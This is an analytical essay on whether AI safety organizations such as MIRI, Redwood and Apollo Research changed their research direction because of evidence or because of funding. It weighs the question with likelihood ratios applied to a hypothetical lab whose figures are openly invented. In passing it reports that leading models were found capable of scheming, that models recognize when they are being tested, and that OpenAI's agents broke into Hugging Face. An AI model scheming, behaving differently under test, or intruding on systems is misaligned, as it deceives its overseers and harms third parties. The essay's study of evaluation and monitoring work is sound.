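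Redwood's main funder stayed the same, but it may still have influenced the new agenda. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and many of its staff worked in the shared office. The agenda grew out of a meeting at which Cotra asked what Redwood would do if it had to make AI systems safe right away. Shlegeris and Greenblatt had discussed similar questions for years, but they found this discussion unusually productive, and Greenblatt was soon working on the subject full time. Cotra's question may have been an intellectual contribution unrelated to her employer's money. But an organization with one main funder is likely to take that funder's questions seriously, and neither side may be able to say how much the money mattered.

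Shlegeris's own unease supports this. In 2025 he said he didn't feel secure about funding, even for projects he was willing to defend. He was afraid to spend $1 million on a dataset that Redwood might have got for half as much, though he was unsure exactly what he feared. Nobody had threatened to withdraw a grant, but the possibility still affected which projects he was willing to try.

On the other hand, Thomas didn't always follow Open Philanthropy's advice, and had ignored its warnings about growth. Leaders motivated by money would also have had little reason to consider closing an organization that could still attract grants. This isn't conclusive, because jobs at AI companies would probably have paid them more. Shrinking to four people in search of better work is perhaps twice as likely if evidence drove the move away from interpretability as if money did. That ratio would be higher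 if the organization hadn't lost its FTX award.

### What leavers can't or won't say

Shlegeris and Greenblatt, the two researchers who stayed, are describing the motives of people who mostly left. Former employees might give a different account, but some can't, because employers sometimes ask departing staff to sign agreements that forbid them to criticize the organization or reveal internal discussions. An outsider who hears no complaints therefore can't conclude that everyone agreed with the pivot.

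People may also keep quiet when no agreement requires it. A researcher who leaves a small field's best-known laboratory will probably need a reference from it, and may later apply to the laboratory's funder. Current employees have even more to lose. Shlegeris believes that some people at Anthropic share his doubts about its interpretability work but don't talk about them.

Many departures have nothing to do with research. People move for a partner's job, fall ill or burn out, and they rarely owe the public an explanation. The critics reported burnout at Redwood, among other problems. An outsider who counts everyone who left in the year of a pivot will include some who would have left anyway.

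The samples are also tiny. Suppose that 60 per cent of researchers who leave after a funding-driven pivot continue the old work, compared with 40 per cent after an evidence-driven one (both figures are invented). If three people leave Larkfield and all three continue with interpretability, the likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4 to one in favour of a funding-driven pivot. If one of them becomes a teacher instead, it falls to 1.5. The 3.4 figure also assumes that the three decided independently. If they are friends who accepted a joint offer from the same university, they made something closer to a single decision, and the ratio is again about 1.5.

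## Was the original question declared solved, failed or merely unfunded?

When an organization changes direction, its leaders can say that they solved the original question, that their work on it failed, that events made it obsolete, or that nobody would fund it. They can also say nothing. Each explanation requires different evidence, and a laboratory that changed direction for money would find some much easier to give than others.

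### Solved

A claim to have solved a question needs a result that outsiders can check. The best-known example comes from the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to eliminate polio. The foundation, later renamed the March of Dimes, says it provided the tools to do so with Jonas Salk's injected vaccine in 1955 and an oral vaccine in 1962. Researchers tested Salk's vaccine on more than 1.8 million children. The head of the trial then declared it "safe, effective and potent", according to National Geographic, and vaccinations began within days.

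The March of Dimes foundation still had a famous fundraising campaign and thousands of volunteers, but there was less and less polio for them to fight. David Sills, a researcher at Columbia University, studied those volunteers in his 1957 book *The Volunteers*, as e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* recounts. The foundation changed its focus in 1958, according to EBSCO's *March of Dimes begins*, and went on to work on birth defects and premature birth. Sociologists call this goal succession, meaning that an organization achieves its goal and adopts another instead of closing.

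The vaccine explains why the foundation stopped looking for one, but not why it stayed open or chose birth defects. Its volunteers and fundraising campaign, which would otherwise have gone to waste, better explain why it stayed open. So if an organization's claim to have solved its original question is true, that strongly favours evidence as the reason for leaving the question, but an outsider still has to ask what drew the organization to the new one.

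No AI safety organization seems to have fully solved a large research question. Researchers have claimed solutions to narrower versions, which can leave most of the question open. For example, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, was working on what MIRI calls the tiling agents problem, which asks when an AI system that can rewrite itself will keep properties such as safety. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) reported that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version and said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." Six years later, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, his colleague Abram Demski still described tiling agents as his main research programme.

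### Failed

People who say their research failed may mean that their approach failed, that nobody can answer the question, or that they were the wrong people to try.

An organization that says an approach failed should point to an experiment or a worked example in which it did badly, like Google DeepMind's published result on sparse autoencoders. Outsiders can also check the claim against what the organization does next. If Larkfield's staff think only that their own method for explaining neural networks has failed, they should try another method on the same question. If they drop the question too, they should give readers a further reason.

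The claim that nobody can answer the question is much stronger, and two unsuccessful years at one laboratory can't support it. It needs an argument that also covers untried methods, such as a mathematical proof of impossibility, or at least a long run of failures by groups with different ideas.

An organization's claim that it was the wrong group to answer a question is hard to support when it's made, because the best evidence would be another group getting further with the same method. This is also the explanation where a lack of money can most easily be the real cause. Larkfield might be wrong for the job because its staff lack the necessary talent, or because it can't afford to hire people who have it.

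A documented failure of an approach suggests an evidence-driven pivot rather than funding-driven drift, for the same reasons as any other specific published result. The explanation "We were the wrong people" barely helps an outsider distinguish between the two until they know why the organization didn't have the right people.

### Overtaken by events

Sometimes a project might still succeed, but the result would no longer be very useful. MIRI closed its Visible Thoughts Project in 2024 partly for this reason. The project began in November 2021 with a bounty of more than $1 million for a dataset that would train language models to show more of their inner workings. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that machine learning had advanced, and that a dataset its researchers could have used in 2022 might be no use if it arrived two or more years later. MIRI also closed the project partly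 because the bounty had not attracted someone who could build an organization around it with little supervision, as MIRI had hoped.

An organization that says an event made its original question obsolete should name the event and explain why the old work would have lost its value even if it had gone well. MIRI did both, but most organizations could do the same after a decision made for money, because there is a big advance in AI to cite every few months. These advances also bring in new funding. The explanation is therefore weak evidence that funding didn't drive the decision, unless other groups working on the same question, with different funders, stopped at about the same time.

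### Unfunded

An organization that says it ran out of money should be able to point to a rejected application or a cancelled award. If its staff then switch to a different subject because someone will fund it, that is funding-driven drift. But a rejection can also be evidence about the research itself. A funder who turns down Larkfield's interpretability proposal may have concluded that the research was making no progress, and calling the work "unfunded" would then leave out the funder's judgment that it had failed.

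The nonprofit that ARIA's £18 million would have paid for lost its funding before it was set up. Among projects that had started, OpenAI's Superalignment team comes close to being a "merely unfunded" case. OpenAI launched the team in 2023 to try to solve the alignment problem in four years, and disbanded it in 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, Leike said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was complaining about resources and priorities, so we can't tell from his remarks whether the research could have worked.

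The fit is imperfect. The team broke up after two resignations, though a company that wanted the research could have looked for new leaders. Leike also gives only one side. Other team members may have had reason to keep quiet. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported at the time that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from ever criticizing the company, and that those who broke the terms risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI's executives later told former employees that the company would not enforce those terms.

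### No verdict

Silence about the old question is weak evidence, like any other missing explanation, but it is stronger when the researchers usually report their failures. If Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which has reported failures before, dropped its next subject without explanation, outsiders could reasonably ask why it hadn't given one this time.

### MIRI's research push, 2017–2020

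MIRI has said how several of its own research questions turned out, and its tax returns are public, so outsiders can compare its leaders' statements with how much money the organization had at the time.

In 2015, MIRI said it might run several research programmes at once when it could support a larger team. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) announced that MIRI had gone ahead with this. The existing programme, Agent Foundations, was mathematical and looked for formal descriptions of reasoning systems that are part of the world they reason about.

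The new programme involved more software work. Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, and even they don't understand how the resulting systems work. Soares wrote that MIRI wanted entirely new foundations that would make a system transparent from the start. Staff tested their intuitions by writing programs, many in the programming language Haskell. A predecessor of the work had been running for about three years, and Soares was optimistic. Nobody involved expected the research "to die soon", and some hoped it would lead to progress on every basic alignment problem.

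Money helped start the push. Soares cited recent financial success as one reason MIRI could pursue new directions alongside the old one, and revenue had risen from $2.4 million in 2016 to $5.9 million in 2017. He also thought good engineers could now contribute, whereas Agent Foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI seems to have needed both the ideas and the money to start the push, so neither definition fits its start.

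### What "largely failed" meant

By December 2019, MIRI thought the research was making "steady progress" but was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later, MIRI said the push had "largely failed". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares listed three possible reasons, which were mistakes in how MIRI did the work, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory. He didn't know which was the cause.

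Those possibilities correspond roughly to having the wrong people, an unanswerable question and a bad approach. Soares was therefore claiming less than a reader might assume. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and a few staff stayed on to try to rescue it. The leaders gave up on it as their main effort partly because progress was too slow. They thought the field had to finish its work before anyone built AI of roughly human ability or better. An institute that thought it had more time could have made the same progress and continued.

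MIRI's leaders then looked for another technical route to the same goal, which fits the claim that an approach had failed. In the 2020 update, they considered housing a variety of research approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or reusing parts of the old theory, but they didn't list policy or public communication as options.

Over the next two years, MIRI supported both research programmes on a small scale, debated with other researchers and published several gloomy accounts of the situation. In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

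### Three reasons for turning to policy

In the strategy update, Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, gave three main reasons for putting policy and communications first, and they support different parts of the decision.

Slow technical progress, at MIRI and elsewhere, explains the loss of confidence in research. But MIRI had reported its own lack of progress three years earlier and had spent those years looking for better research, so slow progress can't explain why it then turned to policy.

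GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 led some MIRI staff to think that dangerous systems might need few further breakthroughs, which would leave less time for research. In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median estimate was nine years until human-level general AI, though one respondent estimated 52. A short deadline makes slow research less useful, but it could just as well persuade an institute to hire more researchers and work faster.

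The public's receptiveness is the reason that specifically supports a move to policy, and it is also the easiest to date. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless* in February 2023 and published an article in *TIME* in March, which was the magazine's most viewed page for a week. Bourgon wrote that the moderate success of MIRI's communications had raised its hopes for an international agreement. In effect, MIRI had tried the new direction on a small scale before committing to it. Public attention was still far from producing a treaty, and Bourgon conceded that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", though he thought every other plan was even less likely to.

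MIRI turned to policy because it judged that research had become less tractable and policy more tractable. It lost confidence in research well before ChatGPT's release and gained confidence in policy after it.

### Could money explain it?

The figures below come from MIRI's tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed.

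| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.4m | $1.8m | $3.1m |
| 2017 | $5.9m | $2.1m | $7.6m |
| 2018 | $5.7m | $3.7m | $8.9m |
| 2019 | $4.8m | $6.1m | $8.6m |
| 2020 | $7.8m | $7.7m | $9.6m |
| 2021 | $25.6m | $6.8m | $29.6m |
| 2022 | $1.9m | $5.3m | $23.8m |
| 2023 | $1.9m | $6.9m | $19.7m |
| 2024 | $1.5m | $6.5m | $15.2m |

Money is a poor explanation for the verdict of December 2020. MIRI had its highest revenue up to that point in the year it gave up on the push, and expected to spend nearly as much the following year. It did depend heavily on one donor, Open Philanthropy, which provided $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million in support that MIRI listed for 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund provided another $903,000. A private warning from Open Philanthropy wouldn't show up in these accounts. But MIRI was telling donors that its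 main project had failed, that it had no replacement, and that its next idea was unlikely to resemble anything popular elsewhere in the field, which would be a strange message if it were trying to please a funder.

MIRI's largest year came after that announcement. Longterm Wiki attributes part of the $25.6 million to a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. By the end of 2022, when the search for a new direction was drawing to a close, MIRI had enough for more than four years at that year's rate of spending. (The totals don't show how much of it donors had restricted.)

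Contributions to MIRI fell to $1.6 million in 2022, $1.2 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024. A simpler explanation than a loss of donor support comes from MIRI (2024), which says it had held no formal fundraiser since 2019 because it hadn't needed the money. A sceptic could argue that MIRI turned to policy because it could see that nobody would pay for its alignment research again. The financial accounts are compatible with either explanation, but the sceptic's would mean MIRI acted on a shortage that was still years away.

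The new direction didn't pay for itself, either. Donors contributed $1.8 million during 2023 and 2024, while MIRI spent $13.4 million, mostly from reserves. In late 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) projected spending of about $7.1 million for the year, which would leave $10 million, and said MIRI didn't know how many of its past funders would support the new work. Yudkowsky and Soares's bestselling book on the dangers of superintelligence had cost far more to produce and promote than it brought in. MIRI had thought a simpler message might be easier to fund than mathematics, so hope of future donations could have played some part in the change, though those donations were uncertain.

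Money probably mattered most to the timing of the decision. At the end of 2020, MIRI had enough money for about 15 months at its rate of spending then. Without the 2021 donations, its leaders would have had to ask for support during 2021 or early 2022, before they had a plan, and might have settled for whichever plan donors liked. The windfall let them spend two years deciding and then choose work that no funder had already agreed to support.

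### The dissent

Lisa Thiergart, whose note in the strategy update objected to the new priorities, managed MIRI's research at the time, so she was partly defending her own department. She wanted more staff doing experiments, and research that would help governments write safety standards, including work on which measurements a regulator should rely on. She also thought that government advisers and AI companies lacked strong technical arguments about the risks, that MIRI might be unusually well placed to supply them, and that philosophical arguments aimed at the public were a poorer use of its time.

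Thiergart didn't argue that the 2017 research deserved another chance, and she raised no concern about donors. She got some of what she wanted. By April 2024, MIRI was launching a technical governance team to study how regulation could work in practice. The team at first consisted of her and Peter Barnett. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, reported that it was to grow to five to eight people by the end of the year.

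An insider's published objection is mild evidence for the parts of the official account she doesn't dispute, because she was well placed to challenge them. It would be stronger evidence if she had written it after leaving the organization.

### What happened to the researchers

Some people who had worked on the 2017 push left around the time of the 2020 announcement, since MIRI was moving away from work that suited them. The Agent Foundations team stayed until the end of June 2024. The two departures followed different verdicts on the research. MIRI never said that Agent Foundations had failed. It praised the team's "stellar work" and explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown increasingly pessimistic that this type of research would produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing.

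MIRI had $19.7 million at the start of that year and could have kept paying the team. Its leaders also considered letting the researchers become an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, with their own restricted funding, but decided against it. An organization short of money would have had good reason to accept that arrangement.

In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one reader questioned whether the decision fit the new strategy. The benefit of halting AI development is the extra time, the reader wrote, so why would MIRI stop sponsoring research that could use it? A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders lacked "enough aggregate hope" in Agent Foundations. The reader's objection was still reasonable, because MIRI judged the work too slow for the time remaining, and its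 own policy, if it succeeded, would lengthen that time.

For the researchers, the problem was money. Demski wrote in August 2024 that he had been out of a job for over a month and had no funding yet. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research, and he planned to, with a page where readers could sponsor him. Supporters set up an organization called AFFINE, which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received only fairly small amounts. Within a few months, MIRI had judged the research too slow, and the people who still believed in it were struggling to fund it. If one of them has since moved to a better-funded subject, that change could well be funding-driven drift, even though MIRI's decision wasn't.

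### A failure that nobody outside could check

The main objection to MIRI's verdict on the 2017 push is that outsiders have never seen most of the research. In November 2018 MIRI adopted a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which most results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step seemed useful, if only because the field would learn what happens when a research group does this (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

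Nobody outside MIRI could tell why the research failed. A published account might have let other researchers judge whether the theory was wrong or MIRI had carried it out badly, which Soares said he couldn't tell. During the 2025 fundraiser, a reader complained that withholding so much work was a poor way to ask the public for money, and suggested that MIRI could at least report each secret project's type, the hours spent on it and whether it was still running.

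MIRI was secretive because it feared its results would speed up the development of dangerous AI. An employee, Duncan Sabien, confirmed this in reply to the reader, but said MIRI had a different reason for not publishing a full list of projects and costs. It wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one, and accepted that some donors would give elsewhere. A contributor to the discussion *On MIRI's new research directions* thought the policy sensible for another reason, that it would help the researchers to focus.

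The timing is evidence against the suspicion that MIRI used secrecy to hide failure. MIRI adopted the secrecy policy when Soares was at his most hopeful, two years before he gave up. The reason for secrecy also remained after the failure, because he and others still thought the theory might be rescued, and a working theory might be dangerous.

Publication might not have settled much anyway. Soares warned in 2018 that outsiders would have to judge the progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations. But secrecy may have contributed to the failure. After his time at MIRI, Demski thought that secret research is considerably slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets, though he added that some at MIRI disagreed.

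Brief comments from insiders are hard to use when the work is secret. Sabien called one research push "absolutely the right bet" but said it produced essentially nothing. He dated it to 2020–21, when the 2017 programme was no longer MIRI's main effort. He may have misremembered the dates or meant a later project, and outsiders have no list of projects to check.

Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce MIRI's 2020 verdict at all, and it cites no specific result. In its favour, the verdict embarrassed MIRI at a time when its income was at a record and it had no new agenda to pitch to funders. Such a verdict seems perhaps three times as likely if evidence drove the change as if money did. If MIRI had published the research, that ratio could have been much higher, or the research might have shown that MIRI gave up too early.

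## How should conflicting indicators be weighed?

MIRI's assessment of its 2017 research push was perhaps three times as likely if the pivot was driven by evidence as if it was driven by funding. Most pivots leave several indicators, which often conflict. For example, an organization may publish a careful explanation of its pivot a month after signing a contract for the new work. An outsider can combine such indicators by multiplying their likelihood ratios, as long as each one adds information that the others don't.

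### Four indicators at Larkfield

The calculation uses odds, which here are the chance that evidence drove the change divided by the chance that money did. Odds of 1 make the two equally likely. Each indicator then changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. Odds of 3 become 3/4, or 75 per cent.

Suppose Larkfield has moved from interpretability to testing, and an outsider starts at even odds between evidence and funding as the cause. (The ratios here are invented.) Larkfield's announcement details the results that convinced its staff that testing had become urgent, and an explanation that good is three times as likely if evidence drove the pivot. But Larkfield signed the testing contract just before it moved, which is twice as likely if funding drove the pivot. Three researchers have left to continue their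 interpretability work at a university, which is also twice as likely if funding was the cause. And Larkfield used to report its failures but has never said whether it thinks interpretability failed, a silence that is three times as likely if funding was the cause.

| Indicator | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance that evidence drove the pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 | 50% |
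| Detailed reasoning | 3 | 3 | 75% |
| Contract just before the pivot | 1/2 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Researchers left to continue the old work | 1/2 | 0.75 | 43% |
| No verdict on the old question | 1/3 | 0.25 | 20% |

The order of the rows doesn't affect the result. Someone who read only the announcement would put the probability that evidence drove the pivot at 75 per cent. None of the three indicators that point to funding is stronger than the announcement, but together they favour that explanation by 12 to 1.

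The answer also depends on the outsider's starting estimate. Earlier in this discussion, the estimated chance that money alone had produced a pivot was about one in three. If evidence accounted for all the rest, the starting odds would be 2 to 1 in favour of evidence, and the same four indicators would leave a 33 per cent chance that evidence drove the pivot, instead of 20 per cent.

The ratios matter just as much, and nobody has measured them. If the detailed reasoning favoured evidence by 6 to 1, and the missing verdict favoured money by only 1.5 to 1, the final odds would be 1, or 50 per cent. So nobody should quote the 20 per cent as a finding about Larkfield. The arithmetic is more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who reach 20 and 50 per cent from the same facts can compare their ratios, and might see that they disagree about the missing verdict and hardly at all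 about the contract.

### When one indicator explains another

Multiplying all four likelihood ratios assumes that the indicators are independent evidence. The departures and the missing verdict may not be independent, because the researchers who left would have written the verdict.

In a hypothetical set of 200 pivots, 100 are evidence-driven and 100 are funding-driven. Researchers leave to continue the old work after 30 of the evidence-driven pivots and 60 of the funding-driven ones, a ratio of 1 to 2. The verdict is missing after 15 of the evidence-driven pivots and 45 of the funding-driven ones, a ratio of 1 to 3. In every case, it is missing because those researchers left.

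Larkfield has both departures and a missing verdict, as do 15 of the evidence-driven pivots and 45 of the funding-driven ones, so the combined ratio for the two indicators is 1 to 3. Multiplying their separate ratios would give 1 to 6, but that counts the departures twice, because they can already be inferred from the missing verdict. The outsider should therefore drop the ratio for departures. The odds become 3 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.5, and the chance that evidence drove the pivot rises to 33 per cent.

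Sometimes the other ratio should be dropped instead. If departures are equally likely to silence a laboratory whatever caused the pivot, the silence is no further evidence to an outsider who already knows about the departures. The odds would then be 3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75, or a probability of 43 per cent. An outsider can tell which case applies by taking one indicator as known and asking whether the other would still be more likely under one explanation.

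Repetition causes the same problem. If Larkfield's director gives the same reasons in an announcement, a podcast and a letter to donors, that is one explanation. A new contract, a round of hiring testers and an office near the agency are also close to a single piece of evidence if the contract paid for the hiring and the office.

### When the pivot needed both causes

So far the calculation has covered only two of the four possible combinations of causes. It omits the case in which Larkfield needed both the evidence and the contract to pivot. This is a problem because a pivot that needed both will tend to leave indicators of both.

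With only the detailed reasoning and the contract as indicators, the two-way comparison gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60 per cent chance, that evidence drove the pivot. A third explanation is that Larkfield needed both causes to pivot, and we give all three explanations equal starting chances. A pivot that needed both has real results behind it, so detailed reasoning should be as common as after an evidence-driven pivot. It also needed the money, so a recent contract should be as common as after a funding-driven pivot.

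The two indicators together are then 1.5 times as likely if evidence alone drove the change as if money alone did, and 3 times as likely if the change needed both. That gives a 27 per cent chance for evidence alone, 18 per cent for money alone and 55 per cent for both. The indicators looked nearly tied between evidence and money only because the comparison left out the most likely explanation, that the change needed both.

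### Apollo Research in December 2024

Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has changed its work several times since early 2025. The indicators conflict on whether evidence or funding drove these changes, and many of them depend on one another, so giving a probability would imply more knowledge than the public record contains.

When Apollo started in 2023, its technical research covered evaluations, which test how a model behaves, and mechanistic interpretability, under co-founder Lee Sharkey. Sharkey had earlier worked on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture, according to *Lee Sharkey*, a profile by the research training programme MATS.

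By the end of 2024, Apollo Research's evaluations were going well. Its *18-month update* (2024) reports that Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and found several leading models capable of scheming, meaning they could secretly pursue aims their developers don't share. The press covered the findings widely, and Apollo was starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft.

Interpretability was at an earlier stage. Sharkey's team had spent six months on a method for splitting a network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, into simple parts that each do one job. The method was meant to split up the calculations that produce a network's activations, rather than the activations themselves, as sparse autoencoders do. Apollo was "cautiously optimistic" after encouraging results on toy networks. The team had also tried existing techniques for spotting deception inside a model,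 and thought they could be one layer of defence but weren't reliable enough alone.

Apollo wanted to do more of this work. Its leaders thought that most interpretability research followed whatever the leading AI companies were doing, and that an organization outside those companies should develop and criticize the methods. They hoped Apollo could become that organization and were looking for a large funder.

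Apollo had income from foundations, governments and AI companies, and its runway averaged nine months, above its minimum target of six. But it lacked the recurring commitments of $1 million or more that it most wanted from philanthropists. Fundraising took so much of its leaders' time that technical work and management suffered. A nine-month runway is short for interpretability research that might need years to produce anything useful, though it isn't an emergency.

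### The interpretability team moves to Goodfire

Sharkey left within six months. Filan (2025) introduced him in *41*, a 3 June episode of the podcast AXRP, as a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had recently left Apollo. Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, who had developed the new method with him, also went to Goodfire. Stefan Heimersheim, another of its developers, worked at the safety nonprofit FAR.AI until February 2026 and then joined Google DeepMind, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Stefan Heimersheim*. It isn't clear when he left Apollo.

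Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* announced on 17 April 2025 that the company had raised $50 million from investors led by Menlo Ventures and including Anthropic. Without knowing the month Sharkey moved, an outsider can't tell whether he accepted the job before or after that announcement. He probably knew about the company's prospects anyway, since he had introduced two of its founders to each other.

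Sharkey explained the move in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a podcast interview from around mid-2025. He said that Apollo had thought it better to "really double down on the evals side of things", which left his team "a bit in the lurch", but that everyone had agreed this was the right step. If so, the decision came before the departures, so the loss of the team didn't cause the change. Sharkey also agreed completely when the interviewer suggested that Goodfire's $50 million had made the job more attractive, and that private money could help the research grow in a way that Apollo's philanthropic funding might not.

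His agreement is better evidence of why the researchers chose Goodfire than of why Apollo chose evaluations. He didn't explain in that answer what made evaluations the better choice or suggest that interpretability had failed. He was also still somewhat involved with Apollo and spoke warmly of it, which gave him a reason to be tactful, though he could still have mentioned any serious disagreement.

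Apollo Research doesn't seem to have published its own account, and its blog lists no posts between 13 December 2024 and 26 November 2025. But Sharkey, who led the interpretability team and had co-signed the December update, was an obvious person to write an assessment of the research. His departure may explain why there isn't one, as at Larkfield, so an outsider shouldn't count the departure and the missing assessment as separate indicators.

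The research was making progress. The team's original method needed many components, each using as much memory as the whole network, and it found the right answer only within a narrow range of settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) instead broke each parameter matrix into much smaller pieces. They trained a predictor to estimate which pieces the network needed for a given input, randomly weakened the others, and checked that the output stayed the same. This recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two that the older method could barely handle. Bushnaq and Braun did most of their work on the new method at Apollo.

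Nobody had yet applied the method to a language model. Sharkey told Filan that he hoped to have a version that worked on larger models in three months to three years. In October 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues reported using a successor to the method on language models in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. This result came too late to show what Apollo should have expected in early 2025. It would count against a claim that the approach was hopeless, but Apollo never publicly made that claim.

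### Investors, products and two seats on the board

On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation. Until then it had operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to another project. Apollo said demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also expected AI safety to become a large market.

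The new company raised a seed round led by 50Y and set up a separate product team to build tools that monitor AI coding agents. Philanthropic funding would continue to support its governance work and part of its research. Apollo also paid the old nonprofit for the intellectual property it took over, at a price set by an outside valuation firm.

Apollo had discussed becoming a company since its launch in 2023, and says it was open with its donors about this. The idea therefore came before the funding difficulties of 2024, although those could have affected when Apollo acted on it.

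Apollo reserved the third seat on its board for a "mission director" to protect its purpose, and will reserve the sixth if the board grows that large. Mission directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress.

The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so the other two directors could outvote the mission director. With six seats and two mission directors, their share of the votes would still be one third. Apollo didn't explain in its announcement who appoints mission directors or who can remove them, which matters when a director may have to oppose a profitable decision. A mission director might still prevent drift by asking awkward questions early or by resigning publicly. But the seats are a safeguard against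 future drift. They are weak evidence of why Apollo became a company, because a company that had changed for money would also have good reason to reassure people this way.

### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, defended the wider idea in *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post that accompanied the announcement. He argued that some products can both make money and reduce the risks from AI systems that could do months of expert research by themselves. He wrote that since late 2024 researchers had begun to see early versions of failures that were once theoretical, and that ordinary customers sometimes ran into them too. A company that solves those customers' problems could learn things that will help with more dangerous systems later.

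He had other reasons for choosing a company. He thought organizations might usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that investors usually provide money faster than philanthropists. If AI takes over much of the economy, safety could become a large market, as computer security has. He wanted people who care about extreme risks to run the leading firms because he didn't think ordinary businesses would build good safety products soon enough.

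Hobbhahn acknowledged that his argument depends on lessons from today's products carrying over to future AI, and that people who think safety mainly needs theoretical progress shouldn't find it convincing. He thought MIRI, for example, should probably stay a nonprofit.

He also said that the main danger for a company like his was "getting pulled sideways". It might start by selling safety tests to AI developers, find that the developers will pay more for tests of what their models can do, and gradually switch to selling those. Or it might find that AI developers are too small a market and build products for other businesses, learning nothing about extreme risks from the work. He was personally worried about motivated reasoning, because there is nearly always some argument that a profitable compromise will help safety in the long run. These arguments are sometimes correct, which makes the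 bad ones hard to spot.

These candid warnings don't favour either explanation much, because a founder who had followed the money could share the same worries. They are more useful for judging Apollo's later decisions, since anyone can check whether its work moves in the directions he described. His evidence was also incomplete. He thought monitoring was the most promising kind of safety product because many businesses would want it and its lessons should carry over, but he conceded that "this has not yet been verified in practice".

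One commenter on the post thought founders should worry less about changing direction. The commenter argued that successful start-ups often do so until they find something customers want, and that a company that grows first can afford to build the ideal safety product later. On that view, funding-driven drift is a normal part of starting a good company. The argument may be right, but it is also a clear example of the reasoning Hobbhahn had said he was worried about.

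His argument for products doesn't explain Apollo's earlier choice of evaluations. He listed mechanistic interpretability among the fields well suited to profitable safety companies and gave Goodfire as an example.

### Moving inside the AI companies

In autumn 2026 Apollo Research turned to embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work within an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators have more often tested a finished model from outside. By 14 October, according to its *AI Agent Monitoring*, Apollo was moving away from outside tests of companies' monitoring systems and would focus mainly on embedded work, which it said would allow a more complete assessment.

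New evidence had arrived in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later investigated the incident. In a 29 September post, Apollo argued that testing a finished model could not have caught this incident, because the problem began much earlier in the model's development.

Apollo also found new demand at about the same time. It had finished a pilot project with Anthropic by mid-July and ran another with OpenAI in September. Both tested the systems the companies use to monitor their coding agents. Apollo could make embedded evaluation its main approach only if AI companies were willing to let its evaluators work inside them.

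A serious incident gives evaluators a reason to ask for more access and AI companies a reason to grant it. An outsider therefore shouldn't count the incident as a sign that evidence drove Apollo's pivot and the demand as an independent sign that money did. Apollo could have responded to either.

The dates of Apollo's earlier statements help a little, because they show that Apollo held the main argument for embedded evaluations before the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published on 20 May, argued that outside evaluators needed to see more because models increasingly recognized when someone was testing them. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) made evaluations the organization's second priority, behind research on how scheming arises, because tests of current models can't predict what the next ones will do. *We need 3rd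 party training run assessments*, an Apollo post online by 8 July, called for outsiders to examine a model's training as well as the finished product.

Apollo's plans seem to have changed later than its arguments. Apollo wrote in a recruitment post that summer, *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, that it still intended to run more outside tests of monitoring systems with several AI companies. By October it had decided to put embedded work first. Any of the incident, the September pilot or better access to AI companies could have persuaded it in between.

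Closer work with AI companies also makes independence harder to protect. Under its conflict-of-interest rules, Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. This would cover an employee who owns shares in OpenAI, but Apollo itself may still want to keep OpenAI as a partner.

### Two readings of Apollo's record

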